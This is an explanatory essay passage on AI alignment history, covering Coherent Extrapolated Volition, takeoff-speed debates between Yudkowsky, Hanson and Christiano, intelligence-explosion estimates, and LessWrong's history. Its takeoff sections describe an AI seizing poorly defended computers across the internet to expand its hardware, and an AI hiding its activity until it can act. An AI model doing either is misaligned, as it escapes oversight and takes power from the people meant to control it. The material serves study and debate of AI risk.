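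Yudkowsky argued against giving each person a separate wish because the programmers would first have to decide how billions of wishes interact, and their decision would be permanent. He favored a collective procedure partly because it could later hand everything over to individuals, while the reverse change would be impossible. He also thought that an infant's volition, extrapolated alone, might not lead to the infant becoming a human adult.

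The proposal depends on people agreeing more as they learn and reflect. Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect this. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes, which knowledge would correct. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, since each side wants the other to lose, whereas the goodwill of people like Gandhi or Martin Luther King extends to everyone and adds up. These are hopeful conjectures, and nobody can test them by extrapolating a real population. Yudkowsky called his evidence "worthless reasoning" when he wrote that most people probably wish to be better.

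Yudkowsky also described how CEV might fail. If only 20 per cent of people are kind, or would become kind on reflection, the other 80 per cent might approve a rule that anyone with a computer may do whatever they like with it, including creating and torturing conscious beings. The 80 per cent would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to exclude the 20 per cent from later decisions. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to add a bill of rights to prevent it, because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

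Yudkowsky proposed an off switch as a safeguard. The programmers could not adjust a running CEV (coherent extrapolated volition) to get results they preferred, since that would amount to taking over the world. They could refuse to go ahead, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. If the answer was no, they might change the definition and try again, with at most three attempts in all. A choice among three options carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, which he thought was about as much influence over the future as the programmers should have.

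A judge with an off switch can reject a future that looks terrible, but Yudkowsky expected any good future to contain things that would horrify people today, as the year 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. The judge would therefore have to tell moral progress from moral disaster, which is much of what CEV was supposed to do. Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident they can align an AI to complicated goals.

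### A life worth living afterwards

Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence might leave people with nothing worth doing. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an immortal life would be meaningless. His example was the opera character Elena Makropulos, who has lived for 300 years at the biological age of 42. Williams thought that her trouble was boredom, and that a person can die too late, after outliving every reason to go on (Mitchell-Yellin, 2021). Yudkowsky called his answer to such worries Fun Theory.

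Before he changed his mind about AI, Yudkowsky (2002) proposed in *Singularity Fun Theory* that fun can last for ever if people stay emotionally involved in problems that are new to them. Someone who has solved the Rubik's Cube gets less from solving another. A smarter mind would also be bored by the four-dimensional version, because it would recognise the same problem, but it would understand harder problems that had previously been out of reach. Humans are similarly bored by puzzles that would occupy an ape for years, and have far more interesting ones of their own.

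There are 2ⁿ different strings of n binary digits, so each extra digit doubles the number of problems that someone could state. Yudkowsky admitted that this doesn't prove that the number of problems a mind can enjoy grows in the same way. His evidence that it does was the single step from ape to human. He needed only one inexhaustible kind of fun, because he was only trying to show that endless life need not be dull.

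He also did not want people to stimulate their pleasure centres directly. He suggested attaching feelings such as anticipation and satisfaction to the stages of a difficult project, as they now attach to preparing and eating a meal. He thought kindness would be harder to preserve. In a world without danger nobody would need rescuing, and helping someone means little unless they badly want something they cannot get alone. You could help a partner conquer a kingdom in an online game, but your help would matter only if failure made your partner unhappy. He was unsure whether a good future should keep some unhappiness so that helping people would still matter.

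Yudkowsky later disowned everything he had written up to 2002, and his site directs readers of this sketch to the Fun Theory essays on LessWrong. The boredom essay, which MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* dates to 18 January 2009, belongs with the later work. The essay treats boredom as a delicate standard that people would want to keep. They want to tire of playing the same level of a video game, even if its pixels change colour slightly, but not of breathing or thinking. A machine that gave people novelty without this standard might endlessly give them the same level with slightly different pixels.

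Fun Theory sets a higher standard for a good outcome. A future without disease or death could still be bad if it left people with nothing difficult to do, and an AI that judged outcomes only by health and pleasure would miss this. The essays also describe a specific kind of future for optimists to hope for, which few arguments about extinction do.

Yudkowsky began publishing "Three Worlds Collide", a serial story, the day after "Value is Fragile". Its human crew meets an alien species that eats its own children, who are conscious and suffer. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes it, the aliens have thought about this practice, could have changed it and chose not to, and their word for "good" translates as "to eat children". If someone ran CEV on this species, the result would endorse eating children. CEV aims at what humans would approve of on reflection, and other minds would not necessarily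 approve of the same things.

The crew then meets the Super Happy People, who have abolished their own suffering and mean to abolish everyone else's. They are kind, much more powerful than humans, and ready to alter humanity whether it agrees or not. This puts readers in the position of the first aliens, facing a stronger civilisation that finds their values intolerable. The story also makes a benevolent superintelligence look less reassuring, because the Super Happy People sincerely want to help.

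The author of a story decides what its aliens conclude, so the story cannot be evidence that real minds would remain so far apart after reflection. Carlsmith traces the mood of such writing to what he calls "deep atheism", a mistrust of nature and of intelligence by itself that goes well beyond disbelief in God. He objects that how far to trust something is a factual question, and that a careful reasoner may find good evidence for trusting parents, institutions or natural processes. He also checked a real experiment that Yudkowsky had used as an example, in which beetles bred for small populations supposedly began eating larvae, especially female ones, but he couldn't find that result in the paper Yudkowsky cited.

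### Who would have agreed to it?

A handful of people at one small charity planned to start CEV. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, says he argued against the charity's plan to build a Friendly AI as early as 2004. In 2025 he called the plan a bad bet even given what people knew at the time, because a small team racing to build a world-altering AI would meet safety problems it could not recognise. He would have preferred to delay AI and raise a generation of more capable researchers. His objection is mainly to the team's competence, and it would hold even if everyone on earth had authorised the attempt.

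Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. In October 2026 she debated CEV with Liron Shapira on his podcast and objected that Yudkowsky had never asked himself whether it was acceptable to "usurp the entire world by making the singularity". She also called his later plan a coup. In that plan, a team at MIRI would build an AI and use it for a "pivotal act", a single intervention drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.

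Shapira replied that consent was already part of CEV, and that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as the work advanced. The 2004 paper supports the first point. Yudkowsky called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more say than anyone else. The AI was to replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against having it act on them. He tested his rules by asking what advice he would want al-Qaeda's programmers to follow if they were building a superintelligence, then applying it to himself. He concluded that neither side should be able to write its own beliefs into the machine.

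But even if CEV predicted that people would consent to its result, they would have had no vote on building it, defining "volition" or switching it on. The programmers would have to do all of that before CEV could predict what anyone would want. Yudkowsky acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". When a reader asked why humanity shouldn't solve its own problems, he invited people to assign the moral responsibility to the Singularity Institute and its donors.

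The same paper contains a stricter rule for ordinary life. Yudkowsky wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He exempted the AI because it would predict people far better than a politician can and would lack the evolved human urge to meddle. That may be a good reason to trust a finished CEV, but it doesn't apply to the programmers, who are as human as the politician. Shapira's second point amounts to a guess about what the programmers would have done.

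The strongest defence is that nobody had a better option. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, agrees that a competent worldwide collaboration would be preferable. Since there isn't one, he argues, preventing catastrophe falls to whoever can do it, and he doubts that a committee would design the future well. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a treaty restricting AI would be hard to enforce, because AI has benefits and anyone who broke the rules would gain an advantage. If someone is going to build a superintelligence anyway, a project that tries to respect everyone's wishes is better than one that doesn't.

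Elmore rejects that condition. She wants governments to stop development and let the public deliberate before anyone decides what to build. If governments can do that, a small group has little excuse for acting without permission. If they can't, her objection still counts against the group's right to act, but people would have to weigh it against what a less scrupulous group might do. By 2024 MIRI itself was seeking an international halt.

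## How fast it would happen: the takeoff debate from 2008 to 2026

A small group can take charge of everyone's future only if its AI gets far ahead of all the others before anyone can respond. Yudkowsky thought this was likely enough to plan for. Robin Hanson, who shared the blog Overcoming Bias with him, disagreed, and they argued about it there for several weeks in late 2008. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Rationalists use "foom", which imitates the sound of something expanding all at once, to mean a very fast takeoff.

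By Hanson's account, he and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence more likely than not to appear within a century, expected its impact to be almost unprecedented, and wanted some people to work on making it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single AI, written by programmers, would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1 per cent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

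The speed of takeoff strongly affects whether the outcome is good. If one AI overtakes the rest of the world in days, its makers get one attempt at choosing its goal, and that goal shapes the whole future. A mistake would be fatal, but a good goal would take effect everywhere, and a plan like Coherent Extrapolated Volition would at least be possible. If thousands of AIs with different owners improve together, engineers can learn from failures in the weaker ones, and no single goal, good or bad, determines the future. Competition might then lead to an outcome that nobody would have chosen.

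### Why one firm's tools rarely stay ahead

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help improve one another. It sells almost nothing and keeps improving the tools in private until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century years before most people, and his skilled team was building tools for making tools. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding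 in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why this would be different for a small team of AIs.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never improved the minds that built them. A better text editor saves a programmer some time but doesn't change her brain, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code gets better at making further improvements. He called the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input "recursivity", and thought it explained why human brains let our species take over the world while Engelbart's tools didn't let him do the same.

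Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when each win makes the next one easier. It narrows when information leaks, and when rivals share standards or buy inputs from one another. The first successful form of life on Earth seems to have left no trace of any other, but the gains from farming and industry spread more widely. Hanson attributed the wider spread mainly to information leaking more easily, which he found encouraging. Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list but disputed how much the leaks would matter once an AI was improving faster than anyone could copy it.

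### Three jumps in economic growth

Hanson expected an explosion that would involve the whole economy. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divided human history into eras of roughly steady growth, separated by sudden jumps. He estimated growth in the hunting era from population, which rose from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years.

| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the era before |
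|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |
| The next era, if the pattern holds | A week to a month | 60 to 250 times |

The doubling times in the last row are slightly shorter than the method behind them implies. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. Even at the slower rate, the economy would be sixteen times as large after a year.

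Hanson thought that only something that replaced human labour could cause such a jump, because wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries and no other input comes close. His favourite candidate was whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain, built from a scan detailed enough for the model to behave as the person would. Building the first one might cost many billions of dollars, but the first copy might cost only millions and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. Factories could produce skilled workers faster than parents and schools can, and the workers would get cheaper as computers did, so the jump would not require a machine more intelligent than a person.

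He predicted that people in such an economy would neither become godlike nor be hunted down by machines. Wages might fall too low to live on, but anyone who owned land or shares in the right businesses would see that wealth grow about as fast as the economy, and a small part of it would buy a comfortable life. He doubted that robots which traded and worked with people would exterminate them, since wars mostly happen between separate groups. Short people, for example, do not conspire to murder tall people. His reassurance applies mainly to people with property. In an economy that changes faster than most governments can pass a law, someone who owns nothing would depend on charity or the state.

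Yudkowsky did not trust the pattern. He thought forecasters do best by comparing a project with similar past ones when there are plenty of them, because people are too optimistic about their own plans. But he argued that when the causes change, forecasters have to think about those causes and accept a rougher answer. For example, he expected much faster minds to break Moore's law, though he declined to say by how much. Hanson replied that he himself saw a 25 to 50 percent chance that the old series would not continue roughly as before.

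Hanson later restated his case in *Foom Debate, Again*, putting the burden of proof on the other side. He argued that dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over a few million years, but growth has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, and most factors do not cause a jump. Hanson wanted to judge it with concepts that economists had already tested on real growth, and he complained that Yudkowsky had made up his own. Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side offers its favourite analogy and nobody asks how the new thing works.

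Three jumps are very little to base a forecast on, and Hanson called them only a weak guide. But they count against treating a takeover by one small project as the normal result of a great innovation. To answer this objection, Yudkowsky needed to show that using intelligence to increase intelligence produces unusually large gains.

### The mathematics of reinvestment

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares an AI to an investor. Someone who holds a bond and spends the interest receives the same amount every year, while someone who uses the interest to buy more bonds gets exponential growth. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the central unknown the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra intelligence a system gains by applying the intelligence it already has. In its simplest form, the question fits into one equation:

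dI/dt = c·I^a

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *t* is time, *c* sets the pace of improvement, and *a* measures how strongly current intelligence speeds it up. Suppose *c* and the starting intelligence are both 1.

| | a = 1/2 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence at time t | (1 + t/2)² | e^t | 1/(1 − t) |
| Intelligence at t = 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Time for the first doubling | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
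| Time for the second | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Time for the third | 1.66 | 0.69 | 0.125 |

When *a* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When *a* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, as with compound interest. When *a* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and for *a* = 2 intelligence becomes infinite at *t* = 1. No physical system can do that, so the equation must stop being true before then, but intelligence could already be far beyond the human level when it does.

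Early measurements would not show which side of the line an AI was on. With *a* = 1.1, intelligence at *t* = 0.9 is 2.6, close to the 2.5 of plain exponential growth, but it becomes infinite at *t* = 10.

The value of *a* is higher if a smarter researcher makes discoveries that many ordinary researchers together could not, and lower if each discovery leaves harder problems behind. Yudkowsky called the pessimistic case on returns the "intelligence fizzle". For most interesting tasks in computer science, he wrote, computing power has to grow exponentially to bring a linear gain. If research is like that, engineers might build millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann and get only slightly more out of them than out of one. He cited human evolution as evidence against this. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the previous step, which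 suggested to him that more intelligence does not become exponentially harder to reach, at least up to the human level. But evolution worked by blind variation, so its record is indirect evidence about engineers who change designs on purpose.

Bottlenecks lower *a* because research needs more than thought. Suppose progress depends equally on thinking and on experiments, so that its rate is the square root of *I* × *E*, where *E* is the number of experiments the laboratory can run. If experiments grow in step with intelligence, the rate is *I*, and *a* is 1. If the laboratory has a fixed stock of computers, *E* stays at 1, the rate is the square root of *I*, and *a* falls to 1/2, because an equally intelligent AI spends more and more of its time waiting for experiments.

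Whether people could keep up with an improving AI might also depend on how long each round of improvement takes, even if the returns were the same. Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor shows how much delays can matter. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago produced on average 1.0006 new neutrons for each old one, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If the pile had produced 1.0006 new neutrons for each old one without counting the late ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

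*Hard Takeoff* describes how an AI could get past the bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need another fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or earns money to rent more machines. Even if 10,000 times the hardware made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and each improvement would then run on all the new machines. He also noted that processors run at billions of steps a second while neurons fire about a hundred times a second. The world might therefore already have far more computing power than it knows how to use, and better hardware would mean a bigger jump when someone found the right algorithm.

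He concluded that a self-improving AI would either "peter out" or go foom, and that a smooth, gentle takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. Readers objected at once. One noted that the growth rate in his own compound interest equation can take any value, with no special value separating fast from slow. The general equation supports this, since every *a* between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stops nor explodes.

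Yudkowsky's best reply was that the speeds people can follow are a narrow band among all possible speeds, so an AI will probably be far slower or far faster. A commenter named Phil answered that an AI starts inside that band, because people do all the early work on it and build its parts. That is a good reason to expect some warning, but it doesn't show how long the warning would last once the AI took over the work.

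### Christiano's slower takeoff

The forecast Hanson tied to brain emulation has held up poorly. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, and that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over the case for gradual change. Yudkowsky's picture of an AI written by hand in a basement has held up little better, since companies now train their models on enormous numbers of chips.

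Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that people usually work out how to build a slightly worse version of something before they build the thing itself. He concluded that someone will have a very intelligent AI before anyone has an incredibly intelligent one, and that the weaker AI will already transform the economy and the balance of military power. The more powerful system will then arrive in a world full of strong AIs and have only a modest advantage over them.

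Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, in a definition quoted by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. World output now grows at about 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years takes 19 per cent a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring growth that no country's institutions have had to handle for long. Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. Christiano was claiming that AI would have large effects sooner, while it was still fairly weak.

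A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* worked out what the test requires if AI can simply substitute for people. If human output stays at 1 while AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only 1/81, so the total had already risen from about 1 to 2, which is a full doubling if human output also grew a little. The takeoff therefore counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 1.125 to 2.25, and the preceding four years add only about an eighth, plus any human growth. This counts as fast, even though AI output grows smoothly in both cases. The commenter had once given a fast takeoff a 30 per cent chance and had since raised it to 40 or 50 per cent.

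In September 2021 Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay line by line, and the two then debated it in writing. Yudkowsky rejected both Christiano's forecast and the use of world output to test it. He expected world output to grow at about 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly died. He thought regulation and habit would keep weaker AIs from changing the economy much, just as a new vaccine took far longer to approve than to design. He also argued that an AI's behaviour might change overnight even if its abilities grew smoothly, because an AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would have reason to lie low, while one that could hide everything would act.

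Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed just as sharply about what human evolution implies for AI. Yudkowsky argued that humans share most of their biology with chimpanzees but have vastly more effect on the world, so a small change in design once produced a huge change in power. Christiano answered that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and usefulness was a side effect. Engineers work on usefulness directly and get paid for every increment, so they should find the intermediate stages that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves such jumps are possible, and that a search for smaller gains might run into one. He said the Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower.

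Christiano has the better explanation of why the gap between chimpanzees and humans was so wide, but Yudkowsky is right that this explanation doesn't rule out another such gap. Neither was certain. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at about 30 per cent, and the chance of the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky described at 10 to 20 per cent. Since then, companies have sold AI systems to a mass market well before superintelligence, as Christiano expected. But world output has not yet doubled in either four years or one, so his test is still undecided.

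Even a gradual takeoff could leave people little time. In a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* puts Davidson's estimate at about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski safely.

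*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that reaching powerful AI soon, but in small steps, might be the safest route, and suggests that people at OpenAI hold a similar view. Yudkowsky's point about idle hardware helps explain why. If researchers wait while chips pile up, a later breakthrough will have more computing power to run on. This argument fails if the people building AI early also build up the chips early, or if the extra years would have been spent making AI safe.

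### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to bet on takeoff itself, because their predictions agreed about most of the years before it and the winner couldn't collect if the world ended. As a proxy, they settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians in the world. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance of gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%".

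Christiano first put the chance below 4 per cent, then raised his figure after looking at the problems and the medal cutoffs. He later explained, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had meant an AI built before the contest. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the end of 2025 instead.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an AI had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, for 35 points out of 42. That was exactly the score needed for gold, so Yudkowsky won on the question of the medal.

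Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability that Christiano did, so it doubles the odds in his favour, which is one bit of evidence. Someone who had trusted the two men's forecasts equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a ratio of only 0.92 to 0.84, about an eighth of a bit. Both men thought gold unlikely, so both underestimated progress, Christiano by more.

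The victory depended on the bet's final terms. Christiano's first version was about solving the hardest problem, normally the sixth, and he would have won it, because neither company's system solved the sixth problem in 2025. The medal is also weak evidence about takeoff, because AI can improve quickly at mathematics through large investments by several companies, which is how Christiano expected progress to happen. Two companies reached the same score in the same month, which seems to fit his view, or Hanson's, better than the view that one project would leave everyone behind.

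### Three loops and the first measurements

By 2025 researchers could roughly estimate the exponent *a*. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) divided AI's improvement of AI into three loops. AI can write better software for AI, design better chips, or, with robots, build more chips. They expected AI to take over software research first, because it needs no physical work and AI companies already have the data. They expected it to take over chip factories last.

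They measured progress in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. The table gives their estimates with each loop added to the ones before it. These estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

| Type of explosion | What AI has automated | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute | Who would hold power |
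|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 3 months to train a model | About 50% | 10^12 times | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, mostly in the US |
| AI-technology | Chip research as well | Many months to make new chips | About 75% | 10^18 times | Also the countries that supply chip-makers, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands |
| Full-stack | Chip factories as well | Years to build factories | About 90% | 10^23 times | Many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

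Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output, meaning *a* is above 1 in the equation. For software, Davidson and a co-author estimated that each doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central estimate is only just high enough for progress to accelerate, and the range includes both progress that peters out and something close to foom. Acceleration seems more likely in factories, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design then raises *a* above 1.

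These estimates partly support each side of the 2008 argument. Davidson and colleagues think a takeoff in minutes, hours or days, like the sudden takeover Yudkowsky imagined, is very unlikely because training a model takes months and computing power is limited. But they think a large software explosion could leave power in one country or even one company, and they warn that its leaders might use AI to stage a coup. The danger of a single winner therefore remains, though it would develop over months, and the scenario *AI 2027* turns it into a story. A full-stack explosion is closer to Hanson's economy, in which gains spread because nobody can grow without everyone else's mines, machines and factories.

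They also describe a less steady path, in which software might improve a thousandfold in a rush and then stall until new chips and factories arrived. A thousandfold improvement is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. Observers could mistakenly expect the rush to continue, or conclude during the stall that the danger had passed.

The evidence that progress might accelerate comes from research done by people. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates by the research group Epoch that each doubling of research input brought 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency in several areas of AI. For chips, each doubling of all research inputs brought about five doublings of computing speed per dollar. An AI that took over chip research would add thinking but not necessarily equipment, so they expect doubling the thinking alone to bring a smaller gain, though probably still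 more than one doubling.

As AI takes over research, the share of the work it does will be a poor guide to how much faster research goes. For example, if an AI finished a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. A steadily rising share could therefore have little visible effect for a long while and a very large one near the end, so gradual automation does not rule out the abrupt change that Yudkowsky feared. But research would not become a hundred times faster if the last few per cent of the work were experiments and training runs that nobody can hurry.

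To find out whether the software loop is accelerating, researchers would have to check whether each advance of equal size takes less time than the one before, after adjusting for growth in chips and spending. If the intervals shrink, *a* is above 1 and one project might still pull far ahead, as Yudkowsky expected. If they lengthen, an explosion would need new chips and factories as well as better software, which is closer to Hanson's view.

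## LessWrong as a forum, and what its readers expected

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff in public, and from February 2009 much of their audience gathered on LessWrong, a forum where anyone could open an account and post. In most years up to 2016, LessWrong readers answered a long survey about when they expected the singularity and which catastrophe they feared most.

According to LessWrong's own history, Yudkowsky started teaching rationality skills because he thought AI safety work required them. He had lost patience with people on the SL4 mailing list who could not follow reasoning he found obvious, and had tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem. He then went quiet to work on AI safety himself, but made less progress than he wanted and turned to teaching. He planned to go back to research once the community could find and train new researchers without him.

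The site ran on software from Reddit, so readers voted posts and comments up or down. The votes a user received added up to a score called karma, and newcomers needed some karma before they could submit posts. Finished essays went into a section called Main and looser ones into Discussion. Members were supposed to have read the Sequences, and they often answered a newcomer's question with a link to the relevant essay. They also shared a vocabulary. To "update" was to change a belief in response to evidence, "akrasia" was failing to do what you think best, and "UFAI" was unfriendly AI. This vocabulary saved regulars from repeating themselves but made the site harder for outsiders to read.

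Many readers found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010. In this retelling, Harry grows up in a scientist's home and tests magic by experiment. The share of survey respondents who had come to the site through the novel rose from 18 per cent in 2011 to 22 per cent in 2012 and 26 per cent in 2014. One respondent in 2012 described the site as a "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter". By 2014, 60 per cent of respondents had read all of the novel published so far, while 28 per cent had read all or nearly all of the Sequences.

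Readers did most of the moderating by voting, but Yudkowsky could overrule them. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. The threat was supposed to motivate anyone who thought the idea through, before the machine existed. Once the machine exists, it gains nothing by punishing people for what they did before, so Roko's argument needed an unusual decision theory, in which the machine sticks to a policy because people in the past could have predicted it.

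Yudkowsky deleted the post, publicly rebuked Roko and banned the subject for about five years. He later said that he had not believed the argument, but thought it wrong to spread an idea that its own author considered dangerous to readers. The ban defeated its own purpose by making "Roko's basilisk" far more famous than the post alone would have, and many outsiders took it as proof that the forum believed in the threat.

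### Karnofsky's review

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity recommender GiveWell, posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong. It was the first serious assessment of the institute by an outsider, and in it he advised people not to donate to the institute. Although he was criticising the life's work of LessWrong's founder, readers voted the post one of the site's most popular up to then.

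Karnofsky thought that a superintelligence designed to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous even if experts had a theory of why it was safe. The theory might contain a mistake that people discovered only after the machine had acted. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about badly described wishes, but Karnofsky concluded that the institute should not be aiming for such a machine at all.

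Karnofsky's alternative was what he called tool AI. A tool uses data to find the action that scores highest on some measure, then displays that action and its likely effects, whereas an agent carries the action out. Google Maps, for example, shows the best route to the driver, who can ignore it or ask for a route without motorways. An agent would drive the car along the route itself. Karnofsky argued that software developers usually build tools first, and that a very intelligent tool could help people solve the remaining safety problems before anyone built an agent.

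He also thought the institute's work would matter only if many conditions held. Someone would have to build a powerful AI as an agent, a theory of friendliness worked out years earlier would have to fit its design, and the builders would have to use the theory. If, for illustration, there were five independent conditions, each with a 60 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. That chance would be higher if one condition made the others more likely.

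Yudkowsky replied in June that tool AI was not an obvious idea the institute had overlooked. He listed prominent thinkers on AI, including I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, who had each proposed something else. He also argued that most of the difficulty lies in the display step. A driver can check a route at a glance, but a plan for curing a disease or running an economy might have thousands of steps and effects that no person could follow. To select which effects to mention, the program would need a model of what people care about, and building one was the problem the institute was trying to solve.

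How much safety a tool adds depends on whether people can check its answers. They can run trials of a new drug it suggests before doctors prescribe it, but if it suggests a plan that works only when carried out all at once, they have to trust it nearly as much as they would an agent. AI companies later sold systems that mainly answered questions, broadly as Karnofsky expected, and then built agents from the same models because customers wanted the work done for them.

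Karnofsky's criticisms of the organisation were harder to answer. He thought that few impressive people were willing to endorse it, that it had produced little work outsiders could test, and that its achievements did not justify its confidence in its own superior rationality. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become its executive director the previous November, accepted much of this and listed improvements he had made or begun, such as a strategic plan and better accounts. Within a year the institute had left the teaching of rationality to the separate Center for Applied Rationality, sold its annual conference and taken the name MIRI. It now concentrated on mathematical research. Some of these changes were under way before Karnofsky's review. He later changed his mind about much of what he had written, and helped direct large sums to AI safety.

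### Decline and relaunch

By 2013 the forum's best-known writers were leaving. An early version of LessWrong's history page attributed this to Yudkowsky, who stopped taking part sometime between June and October of that year, and said others then followed him. Later editors instead listed several causes: MIRI had enough supporters for Yudkowsky to do research instead of building a community, the Center for Applied Rationality worked mostly offline, and more of the members' social life had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. Writers also wanted their own blogs, where they did not have to ask whether a subject belonged on LessWrong.

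Readers stayed longer. Scott Alexander, who ran the early surveys, got 1,636 responses over 40 days in 2013 and 1,503 over 27 days in 2014, and in *2014 Survey Results* he saw no good evidence that the population had fallen. But the site had always depended on a small number of writers. Only 102 respondents in 2012, 103 in 2013 and 102 in 2014 had ever posted in Main, so a few dozen departures could leave everyone else with little to read.

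Because readers had moved to other blogs and social media, the organisers of the 2016 survey addressed it to this "diaspora". They got 3,083 responses, twice as many as in 2014. According to figures in *Calibration Question And Probability Question Analysis* (2016), only about 490 respondents called themselves active members of LessWrong or its meetups.

That November Anna Salamon, of the Center for Applied Rationality, argued on LessWrong that the community needed one place where people could build on each other's arguments and expect everyone to have read the same things. A team led by Oliver Habryka rebuilt the site, opened it as a public trial in September 2017 and replaced the old version the following March. The new version gave more weight to votes from users with high karma, let authors moderate the comments under their own posts, picked out the best new posts for the front page,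 and put the Sequences where newcomers would see them. The site recovered, and a much larger share of it came to be about AI.

### What readers expected

Alexander's surveys are the closest thing to a poll of rationalist opinion from before language models. In 2009 the median answer for the year of the singularity was 2067. The mean was 9899, because at least one person had answered 100,000, and later organisers also had to deal with readers who filled the box with nines. Such answers barely affect the median. The table gives the main results, and the brackets show the range covering the middle half of the dates.

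| Year | Respondents | Median year of the singularity | Most feared: engineered pandemic | Most feared: unfriendly AI | Median chance of avoiding catastrophe until 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | About 170 | 2067 | – | – | – |
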